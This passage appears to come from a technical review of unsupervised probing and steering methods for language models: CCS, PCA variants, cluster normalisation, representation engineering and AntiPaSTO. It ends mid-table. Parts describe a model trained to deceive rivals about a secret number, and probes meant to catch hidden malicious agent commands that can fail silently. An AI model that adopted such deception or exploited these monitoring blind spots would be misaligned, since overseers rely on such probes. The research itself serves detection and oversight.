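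Human preference labels bring a different problem, because people often disagree about which answer is better. If the disagreement comes from independent mistakes, it costs little. Suppose that two annotators choose between two answers and that each chooses wrongly with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = (1 − e)² + e², which gives (1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1.

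The left side of the second equation determines how many more pairs noisy labels require. Annotators who agree 80% of the time need 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many pairs as perfect annotators. At 70% agreement, they need 2.5 times as many.

This calculation fails if annotators make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes raise agreement without improving the labels. Judge models probably do share mistakes. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, compared human and model verdicts on 300 samples. The judge models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, considerably more often than people did. Agreement between people and models was lower, often around 80% and at most 90.33%. The paper concludes that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences, but the higher agreement among models could equally come from shared habits.

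*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that judge models' preferences differed substantially from people's on long answers with citations. In some cases, the judges were influenced by superficial features such as answer length or the year of a cited work. A steering vector built from verdicts influenced by length would partly steer a model toward long answers.

Human labels can also mix several things. *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook on human feedback, lists tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the interface used to collect the comparison among the things that a single preference score combines. Lee and colleagues look for mislabelled data by checking where annotators' labels and automatic scores disagree. This can flag suspicious examples, but someone still has to decide whether the annotator or the scorer was wrong.

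### When nobody can supply the labels

Some labels are expensive to collect. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs an hour to compare two technical proofs, 100 comparisons for one behaviour cost $10,000, and the same number for each of fifty behaviours costs $500,000. No one can yet make other judgements, such as which of two long-term plans will turn out better. People can still state a preference, but they may be choosing the more persuasive answer.

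One way round this is to label easy cases and hope that the resulting direction also works on hard ones. Poulis and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement. The easiest statements required recalling one fact, while harder ones required counting how many of several cities lay in a given country, or working out a sum with up to three operations. The probes transferred much less well after only a few extra steps. Directions for counting and arithmetic also emerged in later layers than those for simple facts, so the best layer for easy cases may be the wrong one for hard cases.

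Deception is even harder to label, because the useful examples are those in which a model has deceived someone and been caught. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows what can go wrong without such examples. In a simple game, a model receives a secret number, 0 or 1, and earns rewards for telling it to an ally and lying about it to a rival. After training, a version of Gemma 2 9B gave every rival the wrong number.

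Jayabahu trained one probe to read the secret number from conversations with allies, and another from conversations with both allies and rivals. On new conversations with rivals, the first probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer, and the second scored 1.000. The first probe could not learn to distinguish the true number from the answer the model was supposed to give, because the two were always the same in conversations with allies.

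A difference of means on made-up activations shows how this happens. Suppose the first number of each activation is the secret number, and the second is twice the answer the model is about to give.

| Listener | Secret number | Model's answer | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) |

With allies alone, the difference between the activations for 1 and 0 is (1, 2). Its dot product with the rival activations is 1 when the secret number is 1 and 4 when it is 0, so the direction ranks them backwards. With all four rows, the mean activations for 1 and 0 are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their difference, (1, 0), tracks the secret number.

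The fix therefore depends on labelled examples of deception, and Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving may not have any. The experiment is also limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, and it may have been detecting only a copy of the number from the prompt. In a variant where a model told to deceive rivals had to infer the number from a comparison, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still recover the number from the later layers, but the model deceived less consistently.

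Better labels did not give Jayabahu a better steering vector either. On the trained Gemma model, adding the direction found from both kinds of conversation made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested. On a Gemma model that had only received instructions to deceive, the direction found from allies alone changed the answers more, but the test could not show whether it pushed the model towards the truth or towards answering "1".

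### What a few hundred labels can buy

A few hundred labels are cheap when ordinary annotators can judge the behaviour, which is a natural objection to the case for label-free methods. For example, 300 human comparisons at $0.67 each cost $201. Buying more labels can also average out random mistakes.

The reply is partly right about narrowness, provided that the labels come from many tasks. Liu and colleagues trained probes on 41 data sets and tested them on kinds of task not included in the training data. The probes' average accuracy was about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model directly. Ten examples from each data set worked about as well as 800. At $0.67 per label, 410 labels cost about $275, compared with about $22,000 for 32,800. When the training data also included examples from the test data sets, the probes' accuracy rose to 79%, so labels from the task itself still helped.

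These results look more encouraging than those of Azizian and colleagues, who found little benefit from combining tasks. However, they combined only six data sets, and they applied their probes to answers the model had generated itself, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly used answers taken from the data sets or written by other models. The test by Azizian and colleagues may be more relevant to steering a model's own writing, because it also used text the model had generated.

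Buying more labels does not correct biases that the labellers share, because the larger set repeats them. It also does not help where nobody can judge the answers or has yet detected the deception, because the necessary labels do not exist.

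## Finding a truth direction from unlabelled statement pairs: contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in a model's activations that fits the rule that a statement and its denial can't both be true. It can therefore be used when nobody knows which answers are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because a model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors, and one trained to get high ratings from them may make errors they can't detect.

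### How the method works

CCS needs a set of yes-or-no questions but not their answers. Each question gives a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". In CAA, somebody marks which text in a pair shows the behaviour. In CCS, nobody marks which text is true. The method runs as follows:

1. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token.
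2. Normalise the activations: subtract the average of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all "No" texts from each "No" text.
3. Set up a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), whose output stands for the probability that a text is true.
4. Adjust θ and b to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the probabilities break the rule about statements and denials.

If the method succeeds, θ is a truth direction.

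Without the second step, the largest difference between the two texts' activations would usually come from the last word. Suppose the first number of each activation depends on the last word and the second on whether the text is true. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives (4, 2) when the right answer is yes and (4, −2) when it is no. If the two answers are equally common, the average difference is (4, 0). Normalising subtracts this average, which leaves only the part that depends on truth, (0, 2) or (0, −2). But if the right answer to every question were yes, every difference would be (4, 2), and normalising would remove the information about truth as well.

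For one question, let p₊ be the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p₋ the probability that the "No" text is true. The loss is

L = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, which is also true of a probe that always gives 0.5. The second term, for confidence, penalizes that probe because it is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. The first term is still needed because a probe that gives both texts a probability near zero would also make the second term small.

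| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a question, the method averages p₊ and 1 − p₋, and predicts yes if the result is above 0.5. The first row of the table gives 0.85, which means yes. The second row swaps the two probabilities and gives 0.15, which means no. Both rows have a loss of 0.05, so minimising the loss can't determine which end of the direction corresponds to true statements.

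Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose which end of the direction meant "true", reporting whichever of the two readings was more accurate. This slightly inflates the accuracy of a bad direction. On 400 test questions, a direction unrelated to the answers would score about 52% on average instead of 50%.

Burns and colleagues also describe a way to orient the direction, that is, to tell which end is true, without labels. If two statements fall at opposite ends, one must be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. The end where this combined claim falls is then the false end. They offer this as a possibility in principle, and it works only if the model can handle such combinations. If labels are available, very few are needed to orient the direction. If a direction separates 71% of questions correctly, a majority vote over 25 labelled questions picks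 the right end about 99% of the time.

### The PCA variant and the 2022 results

A simpler variant, which needs no probe or loss, takes the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair and finds the principal component of these differences. In the invented example above, the differences (0, 2) and (0, −2) differ only in the second number, so the principal component is the truth direction.

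The "Yes" text is true in some pairs and false in others, so the shift for truth varies across pairs, unlike the shared shift that a principal component misses in labelled pairs.

Burns and colleagues tested both versions on ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The table shows average accuracy over five models. It leaves out a sixth, T0, which had trained on nine of the ten data sets.

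| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8 |
| Asking the model, with its answers adjusted to an even split | 67.2 |
| PCA variant | 70.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 |
| Probe trained on labelled examples | 83.7 |

CCS beat guessing by about 63% as much as the labelled probe did. Its accuracy ranged from 12.7 points higher than asking the model on T5, an early Google model, to 2.2 points lower on RoBERTa. It also depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts for the same data set, compared with 6.1 for asking the model.

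In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the strange format may have mattered more than the false answers. This weakens the evidence that the activations still encoded the truth when the output was wrong.

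All six models date from 2021 or earlier, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The test data also had equal numbers of each answer, which favours normalisation and requires labels to arrange.

The small gap between CCS and PCA suggests that most of the benefit comes from the pairs and their normalisation rather than the loss. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) brings the two methods closer together by defining consistency in relative terms, which makes the CCS objective linear. The result is an eigenproblem, the same kind of calculation as PCA.

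### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent across a statement and its denial. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 to every question that contains the letter k, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 to every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every pair, although the probe detects only the letter k.

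Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Reversing any probe's answers on any set of questions leaves a corrected version of the loss unchanged. Reversing an answer replaces each probability with 1 minus itself, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Under the original loss, this lowers the total from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence term rewards only values near 0. Farquhar and colleagues corrected the term to use the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋, which gives the original and reversed answers the same loss of 0.02.

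The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can't express every property of a question, but this restriction offers limited protection. A model's activations often have more dimensions than there are training texts, and a linear probe can then reproduce almost any set of answers on those texts. The probe that training finds depends on salience, meaning how strongly a feature shows in the activations.

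Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) and two versions of T5. In one experiment, they added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the label-free methods then did no better than chance at telling whether a review was positive. The PCA variant separated the texts by the added word instead. CCS's results varied with the random starting point, and many runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

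In a second experiment, each prompt said that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Her opinion and the answer used the same two words, so the methods may have detected whether the words matched rather than a representation of her beliefs. The version of T5 fine-tuned to follow instructions was more resistant, showing the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

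In a third experiment, on the topics of short texts, Alice's opinion was less explicit. In the prompt's examples, she gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. The PCA variant remained accurate in this experiment.

Probes trained on labels worked well throughout, so the activations contained the right answer. The label-free methods missed it because something else was more salient.

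Researchers disagree about whether better rules could solve the problem. For instance, a probe could be required to respect "and" and "or" as well as negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to fail because other people's beliefs are also largely consistent, and representing them would help a model predict internet text. Burns suggested in a 2022 essay that only a few features would be this consistent, so researchers could list them all and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since it could include the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

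### Removing distractions by clustering

The banana result is odd because both texts in a pair contain the added word, so subtracting one activation from the other should cancel its effect. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that it may not cancel because a model may have a separate direction for a combination of features, such as "ends in Yes" together with "contains banana". The difference between the activations for the "Yes" and "No" texts then depends on which added word they contain.

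The invented case can show this with a third number for the combination:

| Right answer | Added word | Difference | Normalised over all pairs | Normalised for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Banana | (4, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 0) |
| No | Banana | (4, −2, 3) | (0, −2, 3) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Yes | Shed | (4, 2, −3) | (0, 2, −3) | (0, 2, 0) |
| No | Shed | (4, −2, −3) | (0, −2, −3) | (0, −2, 0) |

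After ordinary normalisation, the third number varies more than the second, so PCA picks out the added word rather than truth. Normalising the banana pairs and the shed pairs separately removes the third number and leaves only the second, which tracks truth.

Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair, group similar averages with a clustering program, and normalise within each group, so nobody has to specify which distraction to look for. The average should hold little information about the right answer, because every pair contains one true text and one false one. The method relies on this assumption, which they say seems to hold but needs more study.

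The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral 7B, an open model.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation by cluster | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Clustering helped in three of the four cases, though every score stayed below the labelled probe's. Laurito and colleagues also found a weaker distracting effect than Farquhar and colleagues had. Only a few CCS runs on Mistral matched Alice's opinion, though runs on other models did so more often. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the topic experiment on three models, both kinds of normalisation gave high accuracy.

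Clustering doesn't remove the effect of prompt wording. Farquhar and colleagues had found that label-free methods on Chinchilla worked better when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and beware of common myths. Laurito and colleagues found a similar effect on a set of true and false claims, where CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. Clustering changed neither score by more than 0.01. The labelled probe scored 0.81 with both prompts, so the wording affected only how easily CCS found the answer.

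### Labels from easier tasks

Poulis and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which applies what a method learns from easy labelled cases to hard ones, without using any labels from the target task.

The early evidence was encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on questions from primary-school science to university subjects. Models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. According to the paper, easy data may even be the better choice, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

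Other results are mixed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) compared versions of Llemma 7B, a mathematics model. The version fine-tuned only on easy problems did better on hard problems than the version fine-tuned on all problems, but worse across the whole test. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited transfer in either direction between easy and hard questions. The studies may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. The encouraging study relied mostly on human measures such as school grade, while the later one used measures derived from models, and a question that is hard for people may not be hard for a model.

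The poor transfer that Poulis and colleagues found for probes may not hold for every model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that transfer depends more on the model than on the kind of probe, and tests this for negated statements by comparing increasingly capable Llama models.

### A stress test of both approaches

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested label-free and easy-to-hard methods together in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). They suspected that earlier data sets had been too convenient because truth was their most salient feature, they had equal numbers of true and false examples, and every question had an answer. They built data sets that lacked each of these properties.

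The experiments used two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The tests with distracting features used the 8B model, the tests with unanswerable questions used the 70B model, and one of the tests with unequal numbers used both. All methods classified statements, and none steered the models.

| Method | Labels used to build it |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, without examples | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting, which reuses the model's own answers as examples | None |
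| CCS and PCA probes | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| CCS loss combined with the easy-to-hard loss | The same number statements |
| Ensembles of up to 256 random directions or principal components | None, or the number statements |
| Upper limits: a labelled probe and a prompt with labelled examples | Examples of the task itself |

Two of these were new methods that might improve results. Combining CCS with easy labels might exclude distracting features that are unrelated to truth on the easy task. An ensemble combines many directions, which may include the right one even if the most salient direction is wrong. One version of the ensemble uses consensus, reversing any direction that disagrees with the ensemble on most examples. Another gives more weight to directions that work on the easy task. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number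 statements gets about 55 times the weight of one that does no better than guessing.

Canavan and colleagues also used labels in two other places. They oriented the label-free probes by choosing whichever end gave the higher AUROC, so the label-free scores assume that the correct orientation is known. They also chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary school mathematics, which requires answer keys. Both choices help the label-free methods, so the failures count more strongly against them.

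### Cues that are more salient than truth

The first tests used the GSM8K school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the methods had to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues then added a cue to the prompt or to one of the solutions, chosen at random. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that a professor had given the answer in one of the two solutions.

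The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most scores by less than 5 points, and putting one solution in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is the most salient of the three cues.

A professor's answer is normally some evidence about which solution is correct, so a direction for the model's real beliefs might also respond to it. A second test avoided this ambiguity by using LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for whether it was factually correct and another for whether it leaned left or right, and the two labels were uncorrelated.

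With a prompt about political leaning, every method predicted political leaning. With a prompt about factual correctness, every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched the political labels better than the factual ones. Missing knowledge alone doesn't explain this result. A model of this size may lack the information to classify many of the statements as true or false, but that alone would produce answers that matched neither set of labels.

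A similar failure occurred with comments from a news site. The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the results matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this failure, but it had failed on LIAR, so no method avoided the distraction in both tests.

Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on the mathematics problems with the professor's opinion. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. This was a single test, so it doesn't overturn the earlier gains on film reviews, but it shows that they don't carry over to every similar distraction.

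### One-sided training sets

Many uses of a truth direction involve rare events. For example, someone looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code, and without labels they cannot tell what proportion of them is malicious.

On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did much worse than on a balanced set when every training solution was correct, as expected from the invented case. When every training solution was wrong, they did at least as well as on a balanced set. Normalisation should have removed the information about truth there too, and Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising.

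They ran a more realistic test on sequences of ten computer commands. GPT-4o mini had written most of them, either while doing an assigned task or while secretly downloading and running dummy malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, even though it had learned only from comparisons of numbers. The imbalance doesn't affect this probe because it doesn't use this training set. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced set.

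A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method could partly separate the two groups by style, so the scores may overstate how well it would detect real attacks.

### Questions without a right answer

The last challenge mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions something in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

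relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X),

where G stands for the scores on mathematics and X for an equal mixture of the scores on mathematics and politics. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If the political scores all sit at the average of the mathematical ones, it is 100%. It falls below 50% when the political scores are more spread out, or when the two sets have different averages and little else separates them.

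Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on relative confidence. These methods therefore gave nearly as confident scores to political opinions as to mathematics problems. If the average scores were equal, even a value of 60% would mean that the political scores had two thirds of the variance of the mathematical ones.

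They failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated the mathematics from the politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the solutions well but gave confident scores to opinions. An ensemble weighted by the easy task ranked the solutions less well. The labelled probe did well, but Canavan and colleagues had trained it with a target of 0.5 for every opinion, so somebody had to mark which claims have no right answer. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic because a method can easily tell the two kinds of text apart.

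### Failures that stay hidden without labels

The combined methods and ensembles sometimes did better than the others, but none did so reliably across the three challenges. The more serious difficulty for anyone using a label-free direction is telling whether it has failed. Canavan and colleagues could see the failures because they had kept labels for testing, but no such labels exist in the intended uses, such as detecting that an AI system is breaking the law in ways people would not notice. They warn that people might not notice a method is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

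A probe for Alice's opinion can achieve as low a loss as a probe for truth, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. Repeating the training from several starting points exposes the problem only sometimes. In the banana experiment, CCS runs on Chinchilla disagreed with one another, which an operator could have noticed without labels. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the runs no longer disagreed in this way, so their agreement would have wrongly suggested that the probes tracked truth.

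An operator can also insert a known distraction and check whether the method follows it, as Farquhar and colleagues recommend, but this detects only distractions that somebody has thought of. Good results on a standard benchmark are weak evidence because the benchmark may lack features that cause trouble in real use. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on labelled data sets built to reproduce the expected difficulties, including uneven training sets and competing features.

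Steering with the CCS direction helped a little in Li and colleagues' ITI experiments, but they had used labels to decide which way it pointed. If a direction tracked political leaning instead of truth, adding it to the activations could shift the model's answers politically while the operator believed they were becoming more truthful.

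## Deriving a direction from opposite instructions: activation addition, representation engineering and AntiPaSTO

The CCS loss can't determine which end of its axis is true. Opposite instructions usually avoid this problem. A person chooses a behaviour and its opposite, such as honesty and dishonesty, and runs the same text through the model with an instruction for each. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives a direction that points towards the first behaviour, without anyone labelling examples as honest or dishonest.

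### One pair of prompts

Activation addition takes this difference from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" to make the writing more affectionate. To steer the model's response to a new prompt, the operator adds a multiple of this difference to the activations of the prompt's first tokens. The operator still has to choose the layer and the multiple, usually by trying several.

Anything else that distinguishes the two prompts also stays in the vector, because there are no other pairs to average it out. In the earlier table of three invented pairs, pair A alone gives (2, −1), which is 53 degrees away from the average of all three.

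### Many statements under two instructions

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used many texts instead of one pair. Their procedure for honesty runs as follows:

1. Take a set of statements and put each one after two instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world.
2. Cut each statement after every token and record the activation there, so a statement of ten tokens gives ten pairs.
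3. Subtract the "dishonest" activation from the "honest" one in each pair, and reverse the sign of every second difference.
4. Take the principal component of the results.

Step 3 reverses signs because identical differences have no principal component. If every difference is (2, 1), reversing half of them gives a mixture of (2, 1) and (−2, −1), which varies only along the wanted direction. After the reversal, the differences no longer show which end of that direction corresponds to honesty, but the instructions still do.

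The statements were all true and came from a data set that somebody had already sorted into true and false. The calculation doesn't require this sorting, since the same statement follows both instructions. To steer models on TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues took ordinary requests from an instruction-training data set and added an instruction to answer truthfully or untruthfully.

The table shows how often Llama 2 Chat models then gave the highest probability to the one true option among several.

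| Method | 7 billion parameters (%) | 13 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed direction from PCA | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Small trained add-on to the weights | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Difference recomputed for each question | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The fixed direction gained only 3.1 and 6.5 points. Most of the improvement came from running each new question under both instructions and adding the difference for that question, which takes more than three times the compute. Zou and colleagues reported the result as the best at the time, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It was measured on the older multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose options contain clues to the answer.

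That comparison had no labelled steering method, but in a separate experiment Zou and colleagues compared directions built with and without labels, using descriptions of more and less pleasant situations. They tested whether each direction could classify the situations, whether adding it changed the tone of the model's writing, and whether removing it made classification less accurate. The labelled difference of means did best overall, although PCA on unlabelled situations also worked in all three tests. A labelled classifier's direction classified the situations most accurately but barely changed the writing, much like the probe weights in the ITI experiments.

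### The same contrast in output probabilities

The difference between two instructions also shows in the probabilities of the next token. Xia and Deng (2025), in *SDA*, compare the model's probabilities without an instruction, P₁, and with one, P₂, such as an instruction to be helpful. They then exaggerate the difference:

log P = log P₂ + k·a·(log P₂ − log P₁).

The method rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. The printed equation has the opposite sign, but the paper's explanation makes clear that the output should move beyond P₂. Suppose only two words are possible, and the instruction raises the probability of the better one from 0.2 to 0.4. If k·a is 1, the method raises it further, to 0.64. The method also makes the choice of words less random where the instruction has a large effect.

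This method needs no access to activations, but GPT-4.1 must score the model's first attempt at each prompt from 0 to 100. The score s sets the strength a = 2σ(100/s − 1) − 1, which is higher for lower scores. A perfect score gives 0 and a score of 50 gives 0.46. The method therefore needs no labels to derive its contrast, but it does need a judge-model label for every prompt to set the strength.

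GPT-4.1 also judged the results. Across eight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, the steered answers' wins exceeded their losses by an average of 64.4% of all comparisons in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness. Without ties, 64.4% would mean winning 82% of the time. Against Aligner-7B, a model trained on 50,000 preference examples to rewrite other models' answers, the method was ahead on helpfulness and honesty and about 1% behind on harmlessness.

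Xia and Deng used GPT-4.1 both to set the strength and to choose the winners, so the method may be partly fitted to that model's preferences. They also left out an obvious comparison, the same model with the instruction and no further adjustment, so their results don't show how much the exaggeration adds to an ordinary prompt.

### How AntiPaSTO trains its direction

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, argues that subtracting activations finds the direction in which two wordings differ, but that steering along that direction may not change behaviour. The method therefore starts from opposite instructions but trains the intervention.

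The two texts in each of its 800 synthetic pairs differ by one word, for example "You are honest" or "You are dishonest" followed by the same question. The text stops before any answer, whereas AlignEZ has the model write full answers under opposite instructions. At the last token, the two activations are about 95% alike. Clark reasons that if the model would answer the two texts differently, something in the remaining difference must reflect this, though he allows that part of the information may lie at earlier tokens.

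The intervention is an adapter, a small set of trained numbers that modifies some of the model's weight matrices. Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into a rotation of the input, a scaling along each axis and a second rotation. The adapter changes the input rotation and the scaling by amounts that depend on a strength α. At α = 0 the matrix is unchanged, and at α = −1 the changes go in the opposite direction from those at α = +1. An operator can switch the effect on and off while the model runs by changing α, but the adapter has to be trained first, which takes about an hour on a data-centre processor for a model of 4 billion parameters.

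Let d be the "honest" activation minus the "dishonest" one in the unsteered model. Steering at α = +1 changes this difference by δ₊, and steering at −1 changes it by δ₋. The main part of the loss is

a = cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d) · c,

where cos is the cosine similarity and c measures how much of the change stays within a small set of relevant directions. Training tries to make a as negative as possible. With d = (2, 1), four invented cases show what the cosines reward:

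| δ₊ | δ₋ | Product of the cosines |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | (2, 1) | −1 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | 0 |

The first two cases are ideal because the changes are anti-parallel (they point in opposite directions along d). In the third, both settings widen the difference. In the fourth, the changes are opposite but unrelated to d. Adding one fixed vector to both activations would leave their difference unchanged, so this loss rewards only interventions that affect the two wordings differently.

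The first two rows also show that the loss does not retain the orientation the words supplied. Either sign of α can end up meaning "honest", depending on the random starting point, so Clark uses a small validation set after training to determine which one does.

Two constraints keep the training from separating the activations in useless ways:

- The coherence constraint limits how far steering may change the probabilities of the next token. It allows a share of 0.3·√(H + 0.1) to move before a penalty applies, where H is the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. If the model is certain of the next token, the limit is about 9%. If two tokens are equally likely, it is about 27%.
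- The ordering constraint concerns the log-probability of the honest member of a pair minus that of the dishonest one. Steering should raise this gap at one sign of α and lower it at the other.

In tests on Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, removing the coherence constraint lowered the score from 21.4 to 5.2. Removing the ordering constraint lowered it to 17.5, a drop within the variation between runs. Replacing the adapter with LoRA, a common and lightweight form of fine-tuning, lowered it to 1.0.

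### Steering F1 and the main result

Clark tested the adapter on DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 moral dilemmas labelled with the values that support or oppose a proposed action. One dilemma asks whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project. The model answers yes or no, and a flip means that steering changes its preferred answer. Clark added 40 control questions, about topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, whose answers should stay the same.

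His measure, Steering F1, counts the flips in the intended direction, subtracts those in the wrong direction, and sets negative results to zero. If N is this net number, A the number of flips on control questions and T the number of questions about the target value, then

precision P = N/(N + A), recall R = N/T, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A method that flips as many answers in one direction as in the other therefore scores zero. Clark also weights a flip more heavily if the model gave its original answer a high probability, and lowers the score if steering changes the probabilities only slightly.

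The honesty tests on Gemma-3-1B included both simple and engineered prompts. The simple prompt tells the model to be honest or dishonest. GPT-4o-mini wrote the engineered prompts, following a procedure from the steering benchmark AxBench.

| Method | Intended flips (%) | Wrong flips (%) | Control flips (%) | Steering F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9 | 1.9 | 47.0 | 31.2 |
| Engineered prompt | – | – | – | 13.0 |
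| Simple prompt | 10.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 |
| Activation addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AntiPaSTO scored 6.9 times as high as the simple prompt and 2.4 times as high as the engineered one. The larger ratio depends heavily on weighting by confidence. Without it, the percentages in the table give scores of about 32 for AntiPaSTO and 14 for the simple prompt, a ratio of 2.2. The weighting leaves AntiPaSTO's intended flips almost unchanged, at 26.9%, but reduces the simple prompt's to 2.9%, so the prompt mostly changed answers on which the model had been nearly evenly split. Overturning confident answers is arguably harder, but the 6.9 is a ratio of weighted scores and overstates the difference in how many answers changed.

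A bigger concern is that AntiPaSTO changed nearly half of the answers to the control questions, a larger share than it changed in the intended direction on honesty. Without the weighting, the simple prompt is slightly more precise, at 0.39 against 0.37. AntiPaSTO leads on the weighted score because it changes more answers of every kind.

The zeros for activation addition are hard to interpret. This baseline took a mean difference or a principal component over contrast pairs, so it resembles representation engineering more than the original one-pair method. The steering strength may have been too low, although Clark concludes that such arithmetic steering fails entirely. A strong enough push in almost any direction should change some answers, and this one changed none, even among the control questions. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the same kind of vector scored 6.1, compared with 2.6 for the simple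 prompt and 9.3 for AntiPaSTO.

### Other values, random seeds and larger models

Clark trained separate adapters for five other values on Gemma-3-1B. The table gives the average and standard deviation over three random seeds, which set the starting point of training.

| Value | AntiPaSTO | Engineered prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 31.2 ± 5.3 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
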